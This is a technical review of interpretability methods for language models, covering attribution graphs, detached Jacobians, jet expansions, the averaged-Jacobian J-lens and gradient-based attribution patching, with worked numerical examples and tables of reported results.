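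The added constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. This makes some failures easy to detect. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show where the features behind the refusal came from.

### Where attention looks

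Fixed attention weights cause a failure that error nodes don't reveal. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small transformers do this with an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally" and omits the interesting step, which is how the model finds the earlier "Aunt".

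The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the tokens after option B, but it didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

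Attention scores are easier to decompose than attention weights. Before the softmax, the score between two positions is x_qᵀ W x_k, where x_q and x_k are the vectors at those positions and W is a fixed matrix. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. A hundred features on each side gives 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use these interactions to explain attention patterns and add the results to attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes ACC++, which looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a given pair of tokens. ACC++ needs one forward pass and no replacement model.

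### Checking the graphs by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. They multiplied a feature's activation by some factor, often −1, and wrote its altered contribution into the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then ran the remaining layers and measured the effects on other features and the output.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Most of the features for approximate size stayed active, as the graph predicted. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

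Ameisen and colleagues found that, across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the changes differed more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization factors are responsible, since the original model rescales a perturbed vector and the replacement does not.

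These checks are weaker than they look, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in the original model too, so errors caused by shifts in attention can't show up. Direct edges are also almost certain to pass, since one feature's direct effect on another is linear in the original model when attention is fixed. The test mainly shows whether a chain of effects continues, for instance from A through B to C. In the case studies, they also chose the range of layers with the largest effect and often had to push features well below zero to change the output. The results support using the graphs to describe multi-step effects qualitatively under fixed attention, but not to predict how large an effect will be.

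### The detached Jacobian

Freezing can also cover the MLPs without any transcoder. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, observes that in many current models every operation has the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Normalization divides x by a number computed from x. Attention multiplies a linear function of x by weights computed from x. The activation function Swish is x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

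Golden runs the model on an input, holds each A at the value it took there, and differentiates only through the remaining x. In programming terms, this detaches A from the gradient computation. The result is the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix J⁺_i for each input token and reproduces the output vector as

y = Σ J⁺_i x_i.

The linear map has no constant term, so the method requires a network whose linear layers have none. For Qwen 3 14B and other models, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), it was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, which suggests that the remaining error comes from rounding.

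The ordinary Jacobian times the input is far from the output, and normalization shows why. The linear approximation of normalization discards any change along the vector being normalized, so the ordinary Jacobian times that vector is zero. With the divisor frozen, the Jacobian times the vector is the normalized vector.

To interpret the matrices, Golden decomposes them into the directions they amplify most. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the leading output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions to "bridge" and "Marin". Golden also computed a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into that layer on other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices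 capture meaning. They carry the concept into a new prompt, but the experiment did not compare a predicted effect with a measured one, so it doesn't show whether the matrices can predict the effects of interventions.

### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, instead keep everything that the simple part misses as an explicit remainder. A jet is a Taylor polynomial of a chosen order around a base point, so a first-order jet is a tangent. The input to a layer γ is a sum of earlier contributions, say x₀ + x₁. Chen and colleagues take a jet at each contribution, evaluate both at the sum, and combine them with weights that add up to one:

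γ(x₀ + x₁) = w₀ × (jet at x₀) + w₁ × (jet at x₁) + remainder.

If a model has two blocks that each add their output to the stream, expanding the second block in this way, and then the final normalization and unembedding, gives four paths from input to output. One path passes through neither block, two pass through one block each, and one passes through both. The remainder is whatever the four paths don't account for, so the equation always holds exactly. Raising the order of the jets doesn't necessarily shrink the remainder, because the base points may be far from the actual sum. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the expansions as algebraic rewrites for interpretation, not as approximations meant to minimize error.

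They prove that a residual network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs has an exact first-order expansion, though the weights on the expansion's terms may have to change with the input. Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of two contributions, 3 and −1, so it outputs 2. The tangent at 3 gives 2 and the tangent at −1 gives 0, so the expansion is exact if all the weight is on the tangent at 3. If the second contribution falls to −4, the true output is 0 but the tangent at 3 gives −1, so all the weight must move to the other tangent.

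On one sentence, an expansion of GPT-Neo 2.7B had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's logits and gave the same top token at every position. Chen and colleagues had optimized the weights, so this match is partly a result of fitting.

The logit lens is the simplest case, a zeroth-order jet that holds the output constant at its value for the middle-layer vector h_ℓ. A first-order version produced more meaningful words on GPT-Neo, where the logit lens does poorly. But its additional term is a derivative times h_L − h_ℓ, which is the sum of the later layers' updates, so better agreement with the final output isn't evidence that the middle layer already contained the answer.

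### From reconstruction to intervention

Reproducing an output on one input is a very weak requirement for a linear map. For any function with input x and output y, the matrix

y xᵀ / (xᵀx)

gives exactly y when multiplied by x. It contains no information about the function except that single output. The detached Jacobian is far more informative, since it comes from the model's own weights, but its tiny reconstruction error can't be what shows this.

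For the Swish function, a linear map that reconstructs the output exactly can be worse at predicting the effect of changing the input. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the linear map 0.881x, which reproduces the output exactly. The true slope at that point is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises with x. Multiplying this slope by 2 gives 2.182, so the ordinary derivative does not reconstruct the output. However, the tangent line with this slope predicts most nearby outputs better than the frozen map does.

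| Move from x = 2 to | True output | Frozen sigmoid | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |
| x = 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| x = −1 | −0.269 | −0.881 | −1.511 |

At x = 1 the frozen map is off by 0.150 and the tangent by 0.060. The frozen map's slope is 19% too low, so it underestimates the effect of even a tiny change in x by 19%, while the tangent's relative error approaches zero as the change gets smaller. At x = 0 the frozen map is exact, because any function of the form A(x)x, with A finite, is zero there. A frozen coefficient can therefore correctly predict the effect of removing a unit's whole input even when it mispredicts the effect of adjusting that input.

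The choice of what to freeze is also partly arbitrary. Some MLPs compute two quantities, p and q, from the same input and multiply them. If p = 2 and q = 3, freezing p gives the map 2q and freezing q gives the map 3p, and both reproduce the output of 6. If an intervention then sets q to zero, the true output is 0, but the map 3p still gives 6. In Llama's MLPs, Golden freezes the factor that contains the Swish function and differentiates through the other. Freezing the other factor and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would reconstruct the output equally well, but with a different matrix.

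Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and would be very different a short distance away. Golden responds that real inputs are sequences of tokens, so the model never receives the vectors in between. This is a reasonable defence when describing how one sentence produced one output, but it doesn't cover patching, steering and ablation, which create activations that no recorded input produced. Even swapping one token for another is a large enough jump to change every frozen coefficient.

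Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at that point, while the constants added to a local replacement model guarantee only that the value matches. How well the slopes match depends on whether the transcoder responds to changes as the original MLPs do, and on how much the attention weights would have changed had they not been frozen.

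## Theory: what averaging over contexts keeps and discards

The J-lens multiplies a middle-layer activation h by J̄, a Jacobian averaged over contexts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and *U-Space* (2026) both give the usual reason for averaging, which is to separate the model's general tendencies from the particular context. But a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change in h, and the usual reason doesn't justify multiplying J̄ by the whole activation or leaving out a constant term.

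### From small changes to whole activations

Calculus does provide an exact formula for a whole activation. If f is the downstream computation and J(h) is its Jacobian at h, then

f(h) − f(0) = (average of J(sh) for s from 0 to 1) × h.

This average covers the straight line from zero to h, whereas the J-lens averages over activations from other texts. If f(h) = h³ and h = 2, the slopes along the line average 4, and 4 × 2 gives the correct value of 8. If the corpus activations follow a standard normal distribution, the average slope across them is 3, which gives an estimate of 3 × 2 = 6. Averaging along the line wouldn't obviously make a better lens, though, because the model never produces most of the vectors on it.

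A comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that a network of ReLUs and linear layers without bias terms satisfies f(h) = J(h)h exactly, where J(h) is the Jacobian at h. Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces a language model's output in a similar way. Both results need a matrix computed at h itself, so they no longer hold when the matrix is averaged over contexts. For example, the ReLU y = max(0, x) has slope 1 at x = 1 and slope 0 at x = −1. Multiplying each input by the average slope of 0.5 gives 0.5 and −0.5, but the true outputs are 1 and 0.

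Leaving out the constant can change the order of tokens within one readout. A line with slope J̄ that passes through the average activation μ and the average output m has the constant b = m − J̄μ. Including b would add an amount to each token's score before normalization that depends on the token but not on the activation. Leaving it out therefore doesn't affect how much a token's unnormalized score differs between two activations. But if "France" scores 3 and "Paris" scores 2 without b, and b adds 2 to "Paris" and nothing to "France", including it would reverse their order.

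There is also a case for omitting the constant, since a map without one can't gain accuracy from words that are likely in any text, whereas the tuned lens does so in early layers. Du and colleagues describe the product J̄h as "a readout surrogate", not a reconstruction of the final state. On this view, the lens ranks words by how strongly the activation would promote them if every part of it had its average first-order effect. The ranking doesn't estimate the effect of deleting the activation.

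### When the average slope is the best slope

Yan and colleagues try to close the gap with a result by the statistician Charles Stein. In one dimension, let p be the probability density of the activations. Integration by parts gives

E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = −E[f(h) s(h)],

where E is an average over activations and s = p′/p is called the score function. The formula requires f(h)p(h) to vanish at large distances. It turns an average of slopes into an average of the function's own values, weighted by how the density changes.

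For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h),

which is the slope of the least-squares regression line. The same argument works for vectors. If activations are normally distributed, J̄ is the slope of the affine map that best fits f over the whole range of activations, although each Jacobian describes only small changes.

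For f(h) = h³, the average derivative equals the regression slope when h follows a standard normal distribution, but not when it follows a Laplace distribution. For the standard normal, the average derivative is E[3h²] = 3 and the regression slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²] = 3. A Laplace distribution of scale 1 has heavier tails, with E[h²] = 2 and E[h⁴] = 24, so the average derivative is 6 and the regression slope is 12. The Laplace score is −1 for every positive h and +1 for every negative h, so the average derivative weights each output only by the sign of h. The regression weights outputs by the activation's distance from the mean, so it depends more on extreme activations, where the cube is steepest.

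Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, derive a related result about removing a concept. They assume that an activation is a sum of perpendicular concept directions, and that each concept's strength a independently follows the positive half of a normal distribution with scale σ. Along those directions, the average Jacobian's response to a concept equals

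E[a × (output with the concept − output without it)]/σ².

Under these assumptions, the average effect of infinitesimal changes is also a weighted average of the effects of deleting the concept completely. Mackey and colleagues consider the assumptions too strong to describe real language models, but the formula shows conditions under which a lens built from small changes would also measure the effects of large ones.

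### The size of the error

Even the best affine map has some error if f is curved. Let W be the regression slope, D = W − J̄ the difference between the slopes, and S the covariance matrix of the activations. If the averaged map has the constant b, its mean squared error is

(error of the best affine map) + tr(D S Dᵀ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. There is no cross term because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with h.

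| Activations, with f(h) = h³ | J̄ | W | Variance of h³ | Error of best affine map | Error of averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 6 | 12 | 720 | 432 | 432 + 72 = 504 |

In the Laplace case, D is 6 and S is 2, so the additional error is 6 × 2 × 6 = 72. Yan and colleagues add the squared size of D without multiplying by S, which is correct only when S is the identity matrix. In this case it would give 432 + 36 = 468. In the normal case, Stein's result guarantees that J̄ is exactly the slope of the best line, but not that the line is a good approximation, and here it misses 40% of the variance.

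Dropping the constant b adds its squared length to the error. This term is zero in the table because the distributions are centred on zero. If the activations are instead normal with mean 2 and variance 1, both slopes are 15 and the best affine map has an error of 78. The average output is 14 and J̄μ is 30, so b is −16 and dropping it adds 256 to the error. The missing constant therefore causes more than three times as much error as the curvature, even though Stein's condition holds exactly.

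Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the curvature error and the gap between the slopes both shrank in layers closer to the output, as did the measured total error. They conclude that the J-lens fails in early layers because both errors are large there. This supports the Gaussian argument only weakly, since any linear surrogate should do better when fewer layers remain. The early failures may be partly fixable, as *R-lens* reports fewer incoherent tokens in early layers with a different linearization.

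### Doubts about the premises

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed. Some coordinates have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Non-normality alone doesn't make the two slopes differ. Yan and colleagues show that D is the covariance between the output and the score's departure from its Gaussian form, so D is zero for any distribution if f is linear. Heavy tails and curvature together produce the gap, as in the Laplace example.

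The average derivative J̄ and the regression slope W can differ because of context, even when everything is normal and linear. Stein's argument treats the output as a function of h alone, but a transformer's output also depends on the vectors at other positions. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from an earlier word, and h and c are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The derivative with respect to h is 1 everywhere, since c is held fixed. The regression slope is 1.5, because a larger h tends to come with a larger c. The value of 1 is better for finding out what the activation contains. So when J̄ differs from W, it reproduces the output less accurately but does not necessarily misread the activation.

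Mackey and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Integration by parts requires a density that is positive throughout the space, but real activations probably occupy a thin, curved set within it. Outputs on that set determine how f changes along it, but not how f changes when an activation moves off it. Suppose the activations (h₁, h₂) are spread evenly around the circle h₁² + h₂² = 1, and compare

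f = h₁ and g = h₁ + 5h₂(h₁² + h₂² − 1).

The expression in brackets is zero on the circle, so f and g agree on every real activation. Regression therefore gives the slope (1, 0) for both, but the average gradient is (1, 0) for f and (1, 5) for g. Mackey and colleagues prove that changes of this kind can shift the average Jacobian by any matrix, unless some fixed direction is tangent to the set of real activations at almost every point.

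Training constrains these slopes. Mackey and colleagues split the J-lenses of three open models into a part that acts along the set of activations and a part perpendicular to it. Much of the lens's ability to find concepts came from the perpendicular part, although they had expected the part along the set to carry the signal. The Jacobians along the set cancelled more when averaged, especially in the middle and late layers of Qwen-2.5 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. Some of this may be noise from estimating the set's local directions, since the part along the set improved notably on Qwen with more text. But a lens whose signal comes largely from the perpendicular part depends on how the network responds to activations it never produces.

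### Which positions dominate the average

The average also runs over pairs of positions, which contribute very unequally. Yan and colleagues define a pair's Jacobian energy as the squared size of the Jacobian from the source position at layer ℓ to the target position at the final layer. In Qwen3-8B, total energy fell with depth. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of it, and this concentration was greater in later layers.

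The high-energy pairs formed two patterns. In one, the source and target were the same or close together, so the activation mainly affected the next few words. In the other, a few positions influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call the patterns "short horizons" and "sparse concepts" and suspect that all other pairs mostly add noise.

To test this, they built J-lenses from selected pairs only, using the same 200 examples each time. They applied the lenses to six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and counted the combinations of layer and position where a concept appeared among the top ten words.

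| Pairs kept | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 |
| Source and target at the same position | 17.07 |
| Source and target at different positions | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the count by 18%. The gain was largest for multilingual prompts, from 40.07 to 48.40, while the count for questions that required two factual steps fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. The count rises when a lens shows a concept in more places, whether or not the model is using the concept there, and it doesn't fall when the lens shows irrelevant words. The result is promising, but it comes from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

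Splitting the pairs was meant to separate next-word prediction from concept reading, but removing the same-position pairs made both worse. Energy measures only the size of an effect, so two pairs with large but opposite Jacobians would both pass the filter and then cancel in the average.

### Size and consistency

Ostrow and colleagues' theory focuses on what averaging Jacobians over contexts removes. If one context's Jacobian stretches one direction by 4 and a perpendicular direction by 1, and another's does the reverse, each strongly favours one direction, but their average stretches both by 2.5. To look for this effect, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, on texts ranging from Swahili Wikipedia to recipes. They compared how strongly each matrix stretches its 100 most amplified directions, and the mean Jacobian's profile looked different from those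 of the individual Jacobians.

To describe what survives, let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from an activation to the final layer τ tokens later, in context c. For a direction v of length 1, they define three quantities:

- magnitude = average over c and τ of ‖K(c, τ)v‖
- consistency across positions = (average over c of ‖average over τ of K(c, τ)v‖) / magnitude
- consistency across contexts = ‖average over c and τ of K(c, τ)v‖ / (average over c of ‖average over τ of K(c, τ)v‖).

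When these are multiplied together, the denominators cancel, which leaves

‖J̄v‖ = magnitude × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts.

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the average of their lengths. A direction therefore has a strong effect in J̄ only if its effects are large and point the same way across tokens and texts. The formula holds for any collection of matrices, however the activations are distributed. Ostrow and colleagues start at τ = 1, so their version leaves out an activation's effect on its own position, which the J-lens includes.

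The simplest case has two equally common contexts and a single later token, so consistency across positions is 1.

| Response in context A | Response in context B | Magnitude | Consistency across contexts | Size in J̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 on "yes" | +1 on "no" | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The second row is the "opposite day" case. Exact patching in either context would reveal the direction's effect, but a direction with a fifth of that effect counts for more in J̄. Looking at other words doesn't help, because if J̄v is zero, every token's J-lens direction is perpendicular to v, and the activation's component along v can't affect any word's score before normalization.

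Averaging squared responses avoids the cancellation. *JLD* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens to measure how different two images look, averages ‖Jδ‖² for a displacement δ. Responses of +1 and −1 then average to 1. This works for measuring sensitivity, but squaring removes the sign, so the average can't show whether a direction promotes or suppresses a word.

A researcher could also skip the averaging and use the Jacobian from the prompt under study. Mackey and colleagues compared the two on Qwen-2.5 7B, multiplying the whole activation by each matrix. The prompt's own Jacobian gave readouts closer to the model's real output, with a KL divergence of 6.8 instead of 10.4 for the average. It also ranked a correct concept first in 29.5% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the average. But the typical rank of the concepts was almost the same, at 466 for the prompt's own Jacobian and 462 for the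 average. Mackey and colleagues suspect that details of the context add noise to the prompt's own Jacobian.

The average may not need many texts either. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues found in ablations that a J-lens fitted on 10 prompts is almost as good as one fitted on 1,000, and that even one prompt gives respectable results. Each prompt contributes 128 positions, so one prompt already averages over many contexts. The result fits the theory if the directions that the lens reads well have similar effects in nearly all contexts.

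### Measurements on open models

Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 512 Wikipedia articles to fit J̄ from the middle of each network to its last layer, and took the 50 directions that J̄ amplifies most. They measured the three quantities on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, following each effect for 128 tokens. For comparison, they used random directions and three standard methods, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

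In every model, magnitude and both consistencies declined steadily from the first J-lens direction to the last. The J-lens directions were more consistent than random ones, and the other methods showed much less order. Principal components also had large effects, and on Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens in magnitude after the fifth direction. The formula is an identity, so the product of the three quantities had to decline on the text used for fitting. The informative findings are that the order carried over to other kinds of text and that each quantity declined separately. The test covered one layer per model and one fitting dataset. It also used the directions that J̄ amplifies most, while people read token directions, which are mixtures of these.

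The theory also explains why the J-space can account for so little of the variance in activations. None of the three quantities depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can dominate J̄ whether it accounts for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. The J-space's small share of the variance is therefore not evidence that the lens's directions are unimportant.

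### A task with known hidden states

Ostrow and colleagues designed a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state is visible only through the tokens it emits, so that they could calculate the right answer. The model has three independent hidden states, each a position on a ring. At each step, a state either moves at its own fixed speed, with some random drift, or jumps to a random position. About one token in five reveals all three positions and the others are blank, so a good predictor has to remember the last positions it saw and update them. They derived the three quantities exactly for the optimal predictor, a Bayes filter, and used them to predict how the J-lens would rank the hidden states in small two-layer transformers trained on the task.

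The experiments varied one quantity at a time, with eight training runs for each version. States that jumped less often had larger magnitudes, and the J-lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. To vary consistency across positions, the experiments used a stationary state, one that moved a quarter of the way around the ring at each step, and one that moved halfway. Their consistencies were 1, 0.35 and 0.24, respectively. A half turn reverses the sign of the response at each token, so successive effects nearly cancel. The lens again ranked the states as predicted, except in one of the eight runs at the second of the two layers examined. The theory also predicted how persistent a stationary state must be to overtake a moving one in the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, this prediction was exact for the filter and off by at most about 0.07 in the transformers.

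The lens can be adjusted to detect moving states. Before averaging, Ostrow and colleagues multiplied the response at lag τ by e^(−iωτ), a factor that rotates from token to token. Responses that rotate at the matching speed then add up instead of cancelling, and each choice of ω revealed the hidden state with that speed. They suggest using such lenses for information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, but tested them only on this task.

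The experiment varied consistency across contexts by attaching a key to the preceding token that could reverse the meaning of the next observation. With two positions per ring, a reversed observation shows the opposite of the true state. If both keys are equally common, the correct response to an observation is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to zero. The optimal predictor relies on this hidden state as much as on the others, but the state has zero weight in the predictor's J-lens.

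In the trained transformers, the lens again ranked the states in the predicted order, but with more noise. The state with equally common keys had a consistency well above zero, and the more consistent states scored lower than in the filter. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to represent information in a form that doesn't depend on context. For example, if a layer has used the key to determine the true state, that state can have the same effect in every context from then on. Cancellation would then be worst in the layers before the model has resolved the context, and a direction the lens misses at one layer could become readable a few layers later.

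## Comparisons of gradient estimates with exact interventions

Attribution patching is the best-tested of the linear surrogates because its estimates can be checked against exact patching. Patching every component exactly takes a lot of compute, but researchers can check a sample instead. Lens readouts can't be checked this way, because no single run of the model shows whether an activation represents, for example, the number nine.

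### Poor estimates and good circuits

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge scores on a small transformer that completes Python documentation. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't show this, because a least-squares slope also falls when the points scatter. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about 0.52 even if the estimates and exact effects were equally spread out. The worst outliers gave better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues moved these activations gradually from the original value to the patched one, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the tangent at the start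 overestimated the effect.

The same method still recovered known circuits well, because finding a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. Suppose the three edges in a circuit have exact effects of 3, 2 and 1, and a hundred other edges have no effect. If the method estimates 0.5, 0.5 and 6 for the three and zero for the others, R² is only 0.13, but the circuit's edges still have the three highest scores. The result was similar on indirect-object identification (IOI), where a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

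Agreement with a known circuit is a lenient test, since a circuit may match almost all of the known one but fail because it lacks one essential edge. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested faithfulness directly by replacing the activations on every edge outside the circuit with values from the altered prompt and measuring how much of GPT-2's performance remained. Circuits from attribution patching shared most of their components with circuits from exact patching, but on many tasks they were less faithful than circuits from an improved gradient estimate.

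### Averaging the slope along the path

The improved estimate uses integrated gradients, a method that other researchers had devised for measuring the importance of inputs. For a single activation a and a change d, the exact effect is the average slope along the straight line from a to a + d:

M(a + d) − M(a) = (average of ∇M(a + td) for t from 0 to 1) · d.

As x rises from 0.5 to 3, the tangent at x = 0.5 predicts no change in the threshold unit y = max(0, x − 1). If we divide the path into five equal steps, the slopes at their midpoints, x = 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.8, by the total change in x, 2.5, gives the true change in y, which is 2.

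In this form, every component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Hanna and colleagues avoid separate paths by blending the token vectors of the two prompts in five steps and using the gradients from each blend to score all the edges. Blending also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as a metric, because its gradient is zero only on the unpatched run.

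However, when the inputs are blended, each edge's slope comes from runs in which every other activation is also partway to its value on the other prompt. The score therefore combines the edge's own effect and its interactions with those activations. On six tasks, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Circuits built from exact edge scores were sometimes more faithful than either.

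A single gradient can also give a better estimate when taken at the midpoint of the path, as *Whose Effect Is It?* does in its analysis. For y = x³, a move from 1 to 2 raises the output by 7. The slope at 1 gives an estimate of 3, while the slope at 1.5 gives 6.75. The midpoint works well because the errors from curvature in the two halves of the path largely cancel. But isolating one component requires putting only that component at its midpoint, which again takes a separate run for each component.

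### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang stay at the starting point and add the leading part of the error to the estimate:

∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀH d,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric M at a. They never compute H itself. They backpropagate once to get the gradient, take its inner product with d, and differentiate that single number with respect to a. The result is H d, known as a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and a further inner product with d gives the term they need. In their timings, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

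The remaining error is at most L‖d‖³/6, where L bounds how fast H changes along the path. This bound grows with the cube of the size of the change, so the estimate for a large patch can still be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into K equal steps and apply the correction at each, which lowers the bound to L‖d‖³/(6K²). For example, y = x³ increases by 7 between x = 1 and x = 2. One corrected step estimates 6 and two estimate 6.75, so the error drops from 1 to 0.25, as the formula predicts.

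A single corrected step can make the estimate worse when a function bends first one way and then the other, as an attention weight does when its score rises. The sigmoid function, for example, increases by 0.86 as x goes from −2 to 4. The tangent at −2 predicts an increase of 0.63. A single corrected step predicts 2.07, because the curve is getting steeper at −2 and the correction extends that steepening over the whole distance. Five corrected steps give 0.88.

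The one-step correction also fails at hard thresholds, but for a different reason. At x = 0.5, the threshold unit has zero slope and zero curvature, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Zhang and Wang tested models with smooth activation functions, but many transcoders and similar tools have features with thresholds.

A cheaper correction would use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, which a simple formula gives. Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with that of the full downstream network in three model families. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. The component's own curvature therefore gives almost no indication of how wrong its estimate is. (AtP*, GIM and relevance patching take another approach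 and change the gradient rules for particular operations.)

### Results on attention heads

To measure accuracy, Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest exact effects on each prompt. They averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for these heads and divided the average by the range of exact effects. The table shows some of their results as percentages. In the "Greater-Than" task, the model must complete a span of years with a later year.

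| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |
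| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On IOI, five steps removed more than 80% of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. For Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, the same kind of overshoot as with the sigmoid, and five steps brought it slightly below the uncorrected value. Better head scores tended to produce better circuits. On a public benchmark, circuits from the five-step method beat those from plain attribution patching and from Hanna and colleagues' method in five of six settings.

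These figures are for the most important heads, whose effects are also hard to estimate. Typical errors are smaller and depend on what is patched. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 4.1% for attention heads and 4.3% for the outputs of MLP neurons. It was 35% for the neurons' inputs, whose effects must pass through the activation function, and 45% for whole residual-stream vectors. For single features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many small parts, estimated and exact effects in GPT-2 correlated at 0.9996 or higher. Gradient estimates are thus very accurate for small pieces of an activation and much less accurate when a patch replaces all of it.

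### Why factual recall stays poorly estimated

The errors on factual recall are so large that the estimates give little information about the size of an effect. If the five largest effects were 100, 70, 50, 40 and 30% of the range, a method that estimated zero for every head would have an error of 58%. Attribution patching also ranked heads less accurately on factual recall. On average, its top five included 47% of the actual top five heads for Gemma-2-2B and 31% for Pythia-410M, compared with 88% for GPT-2 on IOI.

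Smooth curvature probably isn't the main cause of the error. Integrated gradients with one path per head should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the most accurate estimate available. On factual recall, it came within about half a percentage point of the five-step correction on every model where they ran both, though both were far from the exact answer. The two methods sample the path at different places, so they should agree only if they have captured most of its smooth curvature.

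They would both miss an abrupt change. If the metric jumps by 1 within a stretch that covers 1% of the path, the ten evenly spaced points where the gradients are computed will usually all fall outside it. The choice of prompts may make such jumps more common. For IOI, Zhang and Wang swapped one name for another, but for factual recall they replaced a token with a random one from the vocabulary, which can move activations far in an arbitrary direction.

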